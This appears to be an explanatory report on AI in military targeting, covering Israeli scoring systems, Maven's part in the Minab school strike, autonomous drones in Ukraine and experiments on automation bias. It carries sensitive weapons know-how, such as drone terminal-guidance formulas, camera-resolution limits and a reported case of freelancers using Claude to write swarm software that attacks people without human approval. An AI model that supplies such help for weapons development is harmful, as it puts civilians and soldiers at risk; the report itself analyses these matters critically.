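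Some of this disagreement is about words. A database that combines intelligence about people and gives each a score can work as a target list if an officer takes names from the top. The more important disagreement is over what analysts did with the names. Both accounts may be accurate, since the army described its orders and the officers described their practice. The six officers' accounts broadly agree and partly incriminate the officers themselves, which makes them fairly good evidence that hasty approval occurred. They are weaker evidence of how common it was, because all six officers spoke to the same journalists and the army has released no records to check their accounts against.

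Haaretz reported in 2026 that it had obtained internal papers on another Israeli system, Server in the Sky. The software runs aboard Hermes 450 and 900 drones, detects and classifies targets in flight, and selects which information to send to which forces. If one drone loses sight of a target, the software can transfer the tracking to another. The papers are better evidence than testimony that Israeli software classifies targets, but they concern what drones see and don't cover the identification of people as Hamas members.

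### Why an accurate classifier can produce a bad list

Software that searches a whole population for a few fighters has the same problem as the Patriots in 2003, when friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. In a hypothetical territory of 1,000,000 people, 20,000 are fighters. A classifier finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

It finds 18,000 fighters. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 980,000 people, which is 9,800. The list therefore has 27,800 names, and 9,800 of them, or 35 per cent, are wrong. Yet the classifier is right about 98.8 per cent of the population, a figure that would look excellent in a briefing. In general,

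share of the list that is wrong = (non-fighters × rate of wrong flags) ÷ (non-fighters × rate of wrong flags + fighters × rate found)

| Setting of the classifier | Fighters on the list | Others on the list | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| Finds 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 18,000 | 980 | 5% |
| Finds 95%, wrongly flags 3% | 19,000 | 29,400 | 61% |

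In the last row, commanders ask for more names and the operators lower the score at which a person goes on the list, which adds 1,000 fighters and 19,600 people who are not fighters. The list also becomes less accurate as the war goes on and fewer fighters remain. If only 5,000 are left among the million people and the classifier works as in the first row, it finds 4,500 of them and flags 9,950 others, so 69 per cent of the names are wrong. An army that checked a sample in the first month could therefore infer little about the list's accuracy in the sixth.

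The "90 per cent" that the officers reported for Lavender can mean different things. If it is the share of marked men who were militants, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not. If it is the share of known militants that Lavender found, the list could include many more innocent men. The first meaning is more likely because the army reportedly checked names from the list. Even then, the figure depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant. The officers told +972 that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil-defence workers and men who shared a name with a militant.

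An analyst can remove many of the wrong names from such a list if he has evidence from an independent source that the classifier never used, such as a reliable informant. If he looks only at the phone records behind the score, he will tend to make the same mistake as the software.

### Civilian deaths in Iraq and Gaza

On 2 February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped to find some of that night's targets, and that people checked its work at each step. Iraq's government said the strikes on its territory had killed 16 people, including civilians. Moore's account does not connect the software to the particular places where civilians died.

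The testimony from Gaza describes a general practice, and outsiders can't tell which of the thousands of destroyed homes Lavender or the Gospel had proposed. The officers told +972 that at some stages of the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant, and more than 100 for a senior commander. The army denies setting such limits by category. If the officers are right, even a version of Lavender that made no errors would have led to many civilian deaths, because commanders could accept that many in strikes on correctly identified men in their family homes. The software's main effect would then have been to supply thousands of junior targets. A former targeting official told The Guardian that the army had not bombed the homes of junior militants in earlier wars.

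### The school in Minab

The best-documented case is an American strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported a higher death toll.

The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to satellite images that experts and The Washington Post analysed for an article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By 2017 walls divided the school from the base, and a picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to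 the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff had used a seven-year-old image that did not show the school. An image that old would date from about 2019, when the school had been open for three years and its walls were already painted. Either the image was older than reported, or it showed the school and nobody recognised it.

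In early 2026 the site was entered into Maven with its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command had relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

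Other checks were missing too. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The team did not review the site. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not compulsory. The investigators don't know whether one would have caught the mistake, but it would at least have had someone map the civilians nearby.

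Several writers blame people more than software. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* concluded in March that the first speculation about AI had been wrong. Rebecca Crootof takes a similar view in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), published on the legal site Lawfare. She compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed ten misidentified civilians in 2021.

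They are right about where the error began. People had misclassified the site and failed to correct the mistake for years. Nothing public suggests that a computer-vision model labelled a playground as a barracks or that a language model invented a target. But if the officials' later account is accurate, the software still contributed, because staff treated it as a sort of check when an entry went through Maven, which was only passing the entry on. Whether Maven's ranking also moved the school up the list is unknown.

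Investigators appointed by the United Nations reached a harsher conclusion in September. Drawing on images, video and 73 interviews, they reported that the American failure to update the data and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence", according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, though a criminal court would apply a higher standard of proof. They also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That finding rules out a stray missile and is consistent with a wrong database entry. The US State Department rejected the findings.

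The Pentagon's own findings could settle more of this. Investigators sent them to Central Command in April, according to KEYT, a Californian television station. In October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Until the report is published, the account of Maven's part in the strike rests on what anonymous officials told reporters.

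### The case for the software

Supporters of targeting software can point out that armies made terrible mistakes without it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. American officials blamed that strike on outdated maps and databases, much as they now blame old data for Minab. Large staffs and careful procedures didn't prevent the Belgrade strike. Software can compare more records than any staff could read, and it doesn't get tired or frightened.

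On this view, the time saved is itself a protection. Analysts who no longer spend 97 per cent of their day collecting data can use that time to think about what the data mean. A single map can also show civilians alongside the target and the available weapons, so a commander can see a nearby clinic before choosing a bomb, rather than learning of it from a separate office. Israel's military says it uses an algorithm to estimate how many residents have left a building and marks the result green, yellow or red. The last argument is that a person makes every decision to attack. Adm. Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, wrote in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

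Each part of this case describes something the software makes possible, but commanders decide whether it happens. In Iran, the order for an overwhelming first day left less time to choose targets, so the hours Maven saved went largely into striking more places. The Pentagon had also dismissed most of the people whose job was to consider harm to civilians. An army could use the same software to strike 50 targets and spend a day examining each, but neither the American nor the Israeli campaign was fought that way.

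A shared map helps protect civilians only if it correctly marks where they are. Commercial satellite images showed a painted playground at the school in Minab, but the database behind the map still listed the site as military. Better software might help catch such errors. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps that would send any discrepancy to a person. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. Such checks are the most promising part of the defenders' case, because a false alarm takes an analyst only a few minutes to review, while a missed error can kill people.

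There is no public evidence that Maven, the Gospel or Lavender has launched an attack without a person's approval. But a person did approve the strike on Minab, with a wrong classification on the screen and a first-day deadline to meet.

Faster targeting also requires a lower error rate to keep the number of mistaken strikes from rising. A staff that struck 40 targets a day and got one in 500 wrong would hit a wrong target about every 12 days. At 400 targets a day, the same error rate would produce four mistaken strikes every five days. To keep mistaken strikes at the earlier level, the staff could get only one target in 5,000 wrong. Defenders may be right that the software lowers the error rate per strike, but neither government has published figures that would show whether it has fallen by that much.

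## Drones that choose their own targets, as observed in war

Maven and the Israeli programs still require a person to order each strike. In Ukraine, a drone pilot can lose control of his drone when the radio link fails. The Ukrainian and Russian armies have responded with software that finishes the attack, and in a few reported cases the software also chose the target.

### Why the link fails near the target

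Jamming is often strongest where the pilot most needs the link. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If a jammer and a pilot transmit with equal power, the drone receives the jammer more strongly by a factor of

(distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

Suppose the jammer is on the truck that the drone is attacking, 10 km from the pilot. Halfway there, the pilot's and jammer's signals are equally strong. With 500 metres to go, the jammer's signal is about 360 times stronger, and with 100 metres to go, about 9,800 times stronger. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency reduce this advantage, but it keeps growing until impact. Even without a jammer, hills and trees can cut the link by blocking the pilot's line of sight as the drone dives.

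As an alternative to autonomy, both sides also fly drones that unreel a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. Jammers can't affect the cable, so the pilot can stay in control until impact. But the cable limits the drone's range, adds weight and can snag or break, while autonomy software adds no weight and costs little to copy.

By October 2024 Ukrainian forces were using software from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics that steers drones by computer vision, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Mother Jones (2026) reports that many drones in the war now have such terminal guidance, with AI taking control for the last 500 metres.

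### From a marked target to a chosen one

In ordinary terminal guidance, the pilot flies by video until he sees a target, such as a truck, and then marks it on his screen. The software stores that part of the image. In each new frame, many times a second, it searches near the last position for the closest match and steers the drone towards it.

A drone that always points straight at a moving truck ends up chasing it from behind. Guided missiles have long used a better rule, called proportional navigation, which a drone can use too:

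turn rate = N × rate at which the direction to the target is changing

N is usually between 3 and 5. If the direction from the drone to the truck stays constant while the distance shrinks, they are on a collision course, so the drone turns until the direction stops changing.

A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. The pilot can call off the attack in that time if the link still works. If the link has failed, the software continues the attack. Russia's Tyuvik light attack drone strikes on its own after an operator has chosen the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Its developers announced mass production in May 2025.

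Some systems are harder to classify. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports that the drones used AI to find and strike their targets after losing the signal. "Find" could mean that the software returned to an aircraft the pilot had already marked, or that it searched for one on its own. The difference matters less on a military airfield, where little else looks like a bomber, than it would on a road.

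Developers let the software choose targets by replacing the pilot's mark with a program that recognises broad categories such as "military truck" or "person", according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Before launch, the operator or developer sets the area, the categories and the confidence level the software must reach before it attacks. The drone then attacks something that meets those conditions. In an AFP article carried by Al-Monitor, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy described this as engaging "a target that was not predetermined".

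The size of the search area largely determines how much choice the software has. A drone sent to one petrol station can choose among a few tanks and pumps. One sent over several square kilometres of farmland may choose any soldier, tractor or farmer it classifies as a target.

### Hit rates with and without guidance

Ukrainian sources claim a large gain from terminal guidance, but no controlled trial has been published. In a March 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of attacks succeeded with manual control and 70 to 80 per cent with autonomous navigation. In 2024, an unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters a higher success rate without AI, 30 to 50 per cent for most units, though as little as 10 per cent for new pilots. He predicted about 80 per cent with AI.

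In 2025, Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who flew attack drones for Ukraine, reported that about 43 per cent of his team's flights hit the intended target. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent when he included missions the team had to decline because of weather, jamming or technical faults. His figures cover only one team and include no comparable rate for drones with terminal guidance.

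At a 15 per cent hit rate, a unit uses about seven drones per hit on average, and at 75 per cent it uses between one and two. Even if the real gain is half as large as claimed, an army short of pilots and drones would want it.

But these rates measure hits on whatever the pilot was attacking, not how often he had marked the wrong vehicle. They are even less useful for judging software that chooses its own targets. For that, an outsider would need to know both how often the software attacked the wrong object and how often it hit the object it chose.

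### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The strongest evidence of a deadly attack by a drone that chose its own target comes from the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

Meduza (2026), a Russian news outlet in exile, summarised a New York Times investigation published in August. Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas that had struck the city. They found cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.

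As with the V2U, missing antennas alone don't prove that a drone chooses its own target, as the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The unencrypted data on the drone's small Nvidia computer are better evidence. The investigators found pictures of the terrain for navigation and code that, they said, showed which objects the software had learned to attack, including propane tanks.

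The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that operators had sent the drone to a specific petrol station, where its software was supposed to pick the exact target. The drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded before reaching a tank.

The three people therefore died after a steering failure that could also have happened if the drone's operator had marked a tank himself. Humans decided to attack a petrol station in a city, which put the three in danger before the software chose anything. The case is better evidence of what Russia is testing than of how many people die because software selects the target.

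All the forensic findings come from one side in the war. The reporters saw two similar drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was its product. But the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. According to Rzeczpospolita, Bondar told the newspaper that the attack would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings are confirmed, a condition that The Insider left out.

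### Anthropic's account of Russian swarm software

In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) links to a Guardian war briefing from September as his source for the three deaths. The briefing's headline is about a different story, Anthropic's discovery that Russian developers had used AI to write software for attack drones, and readers could easily mistake the two stories for one.

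In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic identified a small freelance team in Russia that used Claude to write and test code for a swarm of exploding drones. A small language model on board would decide whether to attack, observe or return. The software could choose targets, including those in a "person" category, and order the detonation without human approval. Anthropic's statement doesn't link the software to Zaporizhzhia.

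The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic does not report any combat flights. It believes the developers were not a Russian state body, and it could not verify their claims of government funding. The team started in mid-May 2026, and Ukraine dates Russia's autonomous drone tests in Zaporizhzhia to the same month, so there is little reason to think those tests relied on the team's software.

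The case is evidence that a few freelancers can get quite far with commercial tools, but it also shows how crude the target categories can be. The team trained a recognition program on combat footage from Ukraine and sorted its targets into "enemy" and "friendly". If those were the only two categories, the program could not classify a civilian correctly.

### The test near Bakhmut

The claim that autonomous drones have killed soldiers comes from one person, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker with a commercial interest. He described a 2024 test at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, and New Scientist reported his account in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

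Kokhanovskyy said Ukrainian forces sent ten small drones to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator mode". The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). People chose the area and when to launch, and the software chose and attacked the targets. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

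That is about three targets for ten drones. Several drones may have hit the same truck, but some may have hit nothing or something that nobody counted. The inspection came after the attack, so it could show bodies but might not show what had killed them. In a heavily contested sector, the soldiers could have died from artillery or another drone.

Kyiv has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Kokhanovskyy gains publicity from the story, but he was also describing something Ukraine's rules forbid, which makes it a little less likely that he made it up entirely. Tom's Hardware describes those rules as a ban on letting drones choose human targets in the final stage. Other officials at the event indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with drone companies.

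Repetition has made the claim look better supported than it is. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, calls the incident the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat but adds no new evidence.

Kokhanovskyy's next project is a battery of 64 interceptor drones that still needs a person for the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). One academic inferred from the 2024 test that keeping people involved must have worked better. That may be so, but Ukraine's rules would also explain why the test was not repeated.

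### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The evidence from Libya is older and weaker. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported on fighting from the previous year, when forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2, hunted down and attacked their convoys.

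The panel added that operators had programmed these weapons to attack without a data connection, but its report didn't establish that a Kargu-2 had picked out and killed a particular person in that mode. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could attack without an operator's command. The panel was more independent than Kokhanovskyy, but unlike him, it didn't describe a specific attack or its result.

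| Case | Main source | What the software reportedly did | What a person decided | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Ukrainian investigators, with reporters who saw similar drones | Navigated and was to choose an object at the petrol station | Which petrol station to attack | The fatal drone's wreckage isn't public, and the evidence comes from one side |
| Bakhmut, 2024 | One drone maker | Searched an area and attacked what it found | The area, the time and the autonomous mode | Whether the test took place as described and what killed the soldiers |
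| Libya, 2020 | UN panel of experts | May have found and attacked retreating troops | To use the weapon against those troops | Whether anyone used the autonomous mode and whether it killed anyone |

### How common such weapons are

A Phalanx gun in automatic mode runs the whole sequence from radar detection to impact alone, and a Harpy finds and attacks radars without approval. The Bulgarian news site Vesti reports that Autonomous Weapons Watch, which tracks the use of AI in weapons, found no weapon in routine service in August 2026 that ran the whole sequence alone. Taken literally, that finding is wrong, but it makes more sense as a statement about the newer AI-based weapons.

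Castellanos-Jankiewicz, by contrast, treats the deaths near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia as proof that autonomous killing has begun. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said that autonomous weapons are already easy to buy or make, according to Mother Jones. Both could be right without contradicting Autonomous Weapons Watch, because a weapon can be on sale, or can have killed people in a test, without any army using it routinely.

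CSIS thinks Russia's V2U is probably in the field in fully autonomous form, which is harder to reconcile with the finding. Whether that counts as routine service or a long trial depends on how many V2Us Russia has launched, which isn't public.

Ukraine is also testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets, according to former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza knows of no reported deaths from those tests. By September 2025, Ukrainian drones had been attacking in coordinated groups for much of a year, according to a Wall Street Journal story quoted in Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Day 1,288*. Such groups can divide up targets that a person has already chosen, so coordination isn't evidence that the drones chose their own targets.

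An appeal read at a briefing in Geneva on 25 August (UN, 2026) warned that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans autonomously. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, machines had already done so two years earlier. Either way, the reported deaths from autonomous targeting are few compared with those caused by other drones. In Sudan, drone strikes caused more than 1,100 of 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, according to Mother Jones. Some of those drones were semi-autonomous.

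### What a drone's camera can miss

A drone has to recognise its target from few details and in little time. The width of an object in the picture is roughly

pixels = object's width × picture's width in pixels ÷ (2 × distance × tan(half the viewing angle))

YOLOv5, the recognition program reportedly found on the V2U, normally works with pictures 640 pixels across. With a 90-degree view, a drone flying at 100 km/h would see the following:

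| Distance | Time to impact | Width of a 7-metre truck | Height of a standing person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 18 seconds | 4 pixels | 1 pixel |
| 200 m | 7 seconds | 11 pixels | 3 pixels |
| 100 m | 4 seconds | 22 pixels | 5 pixels |
| 30 m | 1 second | 75 pixels | 18 pixels |

A narrower lens would show more detail but less of the ground, so the drone would take longer to search an area. Developers can add a second camera or a better processor, but this raises the price. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* claims that software trained on photographs of one person could search for that person. With the camera in this example, that person's face would be less than two pixels wide at 30 metres.

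Camouflage exploits this lack of detail. A net breaks up a vehicle's outline, and branches make its surface look like the background, so the software's confidence score may never reach the level required for an attack. But a plywood decoy with the outline of a gun can get a high score. Camouflage and decoys mostly protect soldiers, but they can endanger civilians if an operator lowers the required score to find hidden vehicles.

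Fog and snow hide edges, and low sun creates shadows that look like objects. Maven reportedly had the same trouble in poor visibility, but an analyst could reject its mistakes, which nobody can do for a drone without a link. A thermal camera works in the dark, but a running engine looks much the same to it in a farmer's van as in an army van.

Civilian vehicles are a particularly serious problem because both armies in Ukraine use ordinary vans and pickups. Computer vision often fails when soldiers use such vehicles or wear unusual clothing, according to the report on Vesti. If developers leave the vehicles out of the training pictures, the drone won't recognize real military traffic, but if they label them as targets, it may attack a family driving the same model, since the difference is who is inside and why they are driving.

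The law of war forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering, but recognising surrender requires more than detecting a person. At 100 metres, a raised arm would be thinner than one pixel in the example above. Even with a much better camera, the software would need training to recognise surrender and a rule for breaking off the attack. A soldier who leaves his trench and stands still in the open may also be easier for the software to detect than one who hides, so surrendering could put him in more danger.

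A drone pilot can respond to a gesture of surrender. In May 2023, a Russian soldier near Bakhmut signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up. The crew dropped him a note and used the drone to lead him to Ukrainian positions. If the drone had been in the mode Kokhanovskyy described, no one would have been watching to see the soldier's signal.

### What armies gain and what the operator no longer knows

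One military argument for drones that choose their own targets is that pilots are scarce, often work near the front, and can reveal their location when they transmit. The Russian freelancers' project included a module for locating enemy drone operators by their control signals. A drone that needs no control signal doesn't expose its crew in this way, and one crew can launch several at once.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone software company, argues that a computer can spot a target and react faster than a person. He told the BBC that thousands of autonomous interceptors could be in place by the end of 2026. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, said that no such system existed yet, although some devices had parts of it, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. Interceptors are the easier kind of autonomous weapon to justify, because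 the attack drones they target have no one on board.

Autonomy could also reduce stray hits. A drone that loses its link without terminal guidance may crash wherever it is, while one with a lock can continue to the vehicle that the pilot marked. The United States and its allies also say that machines don't panic, tire or seek revenge, according to the report on Vesti. These are real advantages, but the argument about stray hits supports software that guides a drone to a target a person chose much better than it supports software that chooses the target, because accurate guidance doesn't correct a misidentification.

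Most of the claimed improvement in hit rates, from 15 to 75 per cent, also comes from the lock. Letting the software choose targets mainly helps when the link fails before the pilot has seen a target, or when there are more drones than pilots. Armies under heavy jamming will value that, but the gain is smaller than the full claimed improvement, and letting the software choose introduces a new kind of error.

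Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that operators in such attacks select "a target category, not a victim". Defenders can reply that an artillery crew shelling a wood doesn't know who is in it either. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the crew has chosen where the shells should land, and an observer can correct or stop the next one. Someone who launches a searching drone doesn't know where in the area it will strike, and people may have entered since he last saw it. The objection is therefore weak for a drone sent for a few minutes to a trench line that civilians have left, and very strong for one sent over a town.

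Checking an attack afterwards can be harder too. Small Wars Journal warns that a drone without a link to its operator may leave no operator's log or video, so even the army that launched it may not know what it hit. In Zaporizhzhia, however, investigators could read the target categories from the drone's computer. Russia could prevent that by encrypting the data on the next version.

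## Experiments on how well people check a machine's recommendations

No one is there to correct a drone that chooses its own target, but armed forces defend most other military AI by saying that a person makes the final decision. Adm. Brad Cooper of US Central Command gave that assurance during the war with Iran. In the same statement, he praised AI for turning work that used to take hours or days "into seconds", according to Democracy Now!'s *Speeding Up the “Kill Chain”*. The two claims are in tension because a person needs time to check the AI's work.

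Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Democracy Now! that the line between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is superficial in practice if the person only rubber-stamps what the software proposes. Witnesses at a Washington hearing in September 2026 similarly argued that an approval button doesn't prove that anyone is in control, since the reviewer may lack the time, information or ability to object (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Cooper and his critics disagree about how people behave, which researchers can test by giving people wrong advice and counting how often they take it.

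### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias can lead people to make errors of commission, in which they act on a machine's wrong advice, or errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. If the officials who described the Minab school strike are right, staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence made an error of omission.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when the machine has the better record. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the crew of the *Vincennes* as an example. The paper overstates what the ship's Aegis system did when it says the system had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The system had only measured the aircraft's climb correctly, though the crew did disregard that accurate data.

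Other biases may add to these. Wood and colleagues mention action bias, a preference for acting over waiting, and framing effects, in which the way a choice is presented changes the decision. Both could affect a reviewer who sees a target already boxed, labelled and matched with a bomb.

### The aircraft test

The main experiment on soldiers uses a task that Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn first gave to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. The samples represented the adult population in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and city dwellers in China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own side or the enemy. The clues were the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail.

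After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In the five easier rounds, they could still work out the answer from the picture. In the five harder ones, the researchers completely hid one of the three features.

Each participant answered first and then, in most rounds, received a recommendation said to come from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether its advice was right. The participant could then keep the first answer or change it.

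Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Participants in the full sample were also more likely to switch their answers when the researchers described the adviser as well tested.

In May 2025 the researchers gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 took part in return for a tiny bonus to their course mark. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

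| | General public (702) | West Point cadets (236) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as reported | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Same, as a share of rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Didn't switch to correct AI advice, as reported | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The reported rates of 9.0 and 3.9 per cent seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The adjusted rates are more useful because they cover only rounds in which the advice was wrong. They also allow for differences in age, sex, knowledge of AI, trust in AI and skill in the practice rounds. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets, don't overlap. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 61 per cent lower.

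The algorithm aversion figures, at about 45 per cent, are much less informative. The advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so 45 per cent of all rounds is nearly every round in which a participant could count as averse. Many of these participants must have answered correctly at the start and had no reason to switch. The experiment therefore gives little support to the paper's conclusion that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice.

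### What could explain the cadets' advantage

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military and AI training made them better at judging when to trust the software, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets did know more about AI, with 14 per cent answering both of the survey's factual questions about it correctly, compared with 0.3 per cent of the original 9,000. But if lessons about AI were the main cause, knowledge of AI would probably have predicted who followed wrong advice, and it didn't once the researchers accounted for the other differences.

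Skill is another possible explanation. The public answered correctly 52 per cent of the time in practice, barely better than chance with two possible answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Practice scores didn't predict the errors, which counts against this explanation, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The groups also differed in ways the researchers couldn't fully control for. The cadets were all American, 72 per cent of them were men, and they took the test three years after the public did, when chatbots had become common.

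The cadets paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers called it extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when they called it unfinished. The public's rates were almost the same, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. (The paper's summary table shows overall switching about twice as high as these figures, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact percentages.)

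The academy tries to teach this habit, but it gave the cadets no advantage in the experiment because the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. In the field, a supplier or procurement office writes the description. An officer who relies on it will trust the software the right amount only if that supplier or office tested it honestly and in conditions like those the officer faces.

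Both groups followed the AI and the human analyst about equally often. Among the cadets, the rates were 6.5 per cent for the AI and 6.1 per cent for the analyst, a difference that could easily be chance. The test may therefore have measured a general willingness to take advice more than any response specific to machines. That is mildly reassuring about AI itself, but an AI can send an officer far more recommendations in an hour than a human analyst can.

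### How close the tests come to real targeting

The aircraft test most resembles the task of the Patriot crews of 2003, who had about a minute to tell friend from foe. It is much less like the work of a Maven user. The cadets had the evidence on the screen and only had to compare shapes, while someone reviewing a proposed strike on a building has to ask who uses it now, how old the intelligence is and who lives next door, and much of that information may be missing from the file.

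Two features of the test probably made automation bias look rarer than it would be in a headquarters. Participants had to give their own answer before seeing the advice, while a Maven user sees the software's label from the start. The advice was also wrong half the time. In a 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. After a long run of correct proposals, people have little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

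The test didn't measure errors of omission, since participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Their mistakes also put no lives at risk. In combat, people might be more careful for fear of killing civilians, or less careful for fear of letting a missile through.

Experiments on serving officers or intelligence analysts are scarce. Kahn and colleagues describe their own as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Earlier surveys of military personnel by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow found that they trusted AI in theory but took a conservative view of how the military should use and oversee it. The cadets were also cautious. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public clearly tended to agree. But cautious attitudes on a questionnaire don't show what the same officer would do late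 at night with 40 proposals to review.

Medicine offers better evidence on experienced professionals. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82 per cent when the suggestion was right to 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Unlike the cadets, the radiologists saw the suggestion before giving an answer of their own.

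### How much time a reviewer has

As a hypothetical example, suppose a headquarters has ten reviewers on duty at all times and each proposal goes to one of them. If the software makes 1,000 proposals a day, the reviewers have 14,400 minutes in total (10 × 24 × 60), or 14.4 minutes per proposal. If it makes 1,000 proposals an hour, they have 600 minutes, or 36 seconds per proposal.

| Proposals | One reviewer for each | Two reviewers for each |
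|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 14.4 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour | 36 seconds | 18 seconds |

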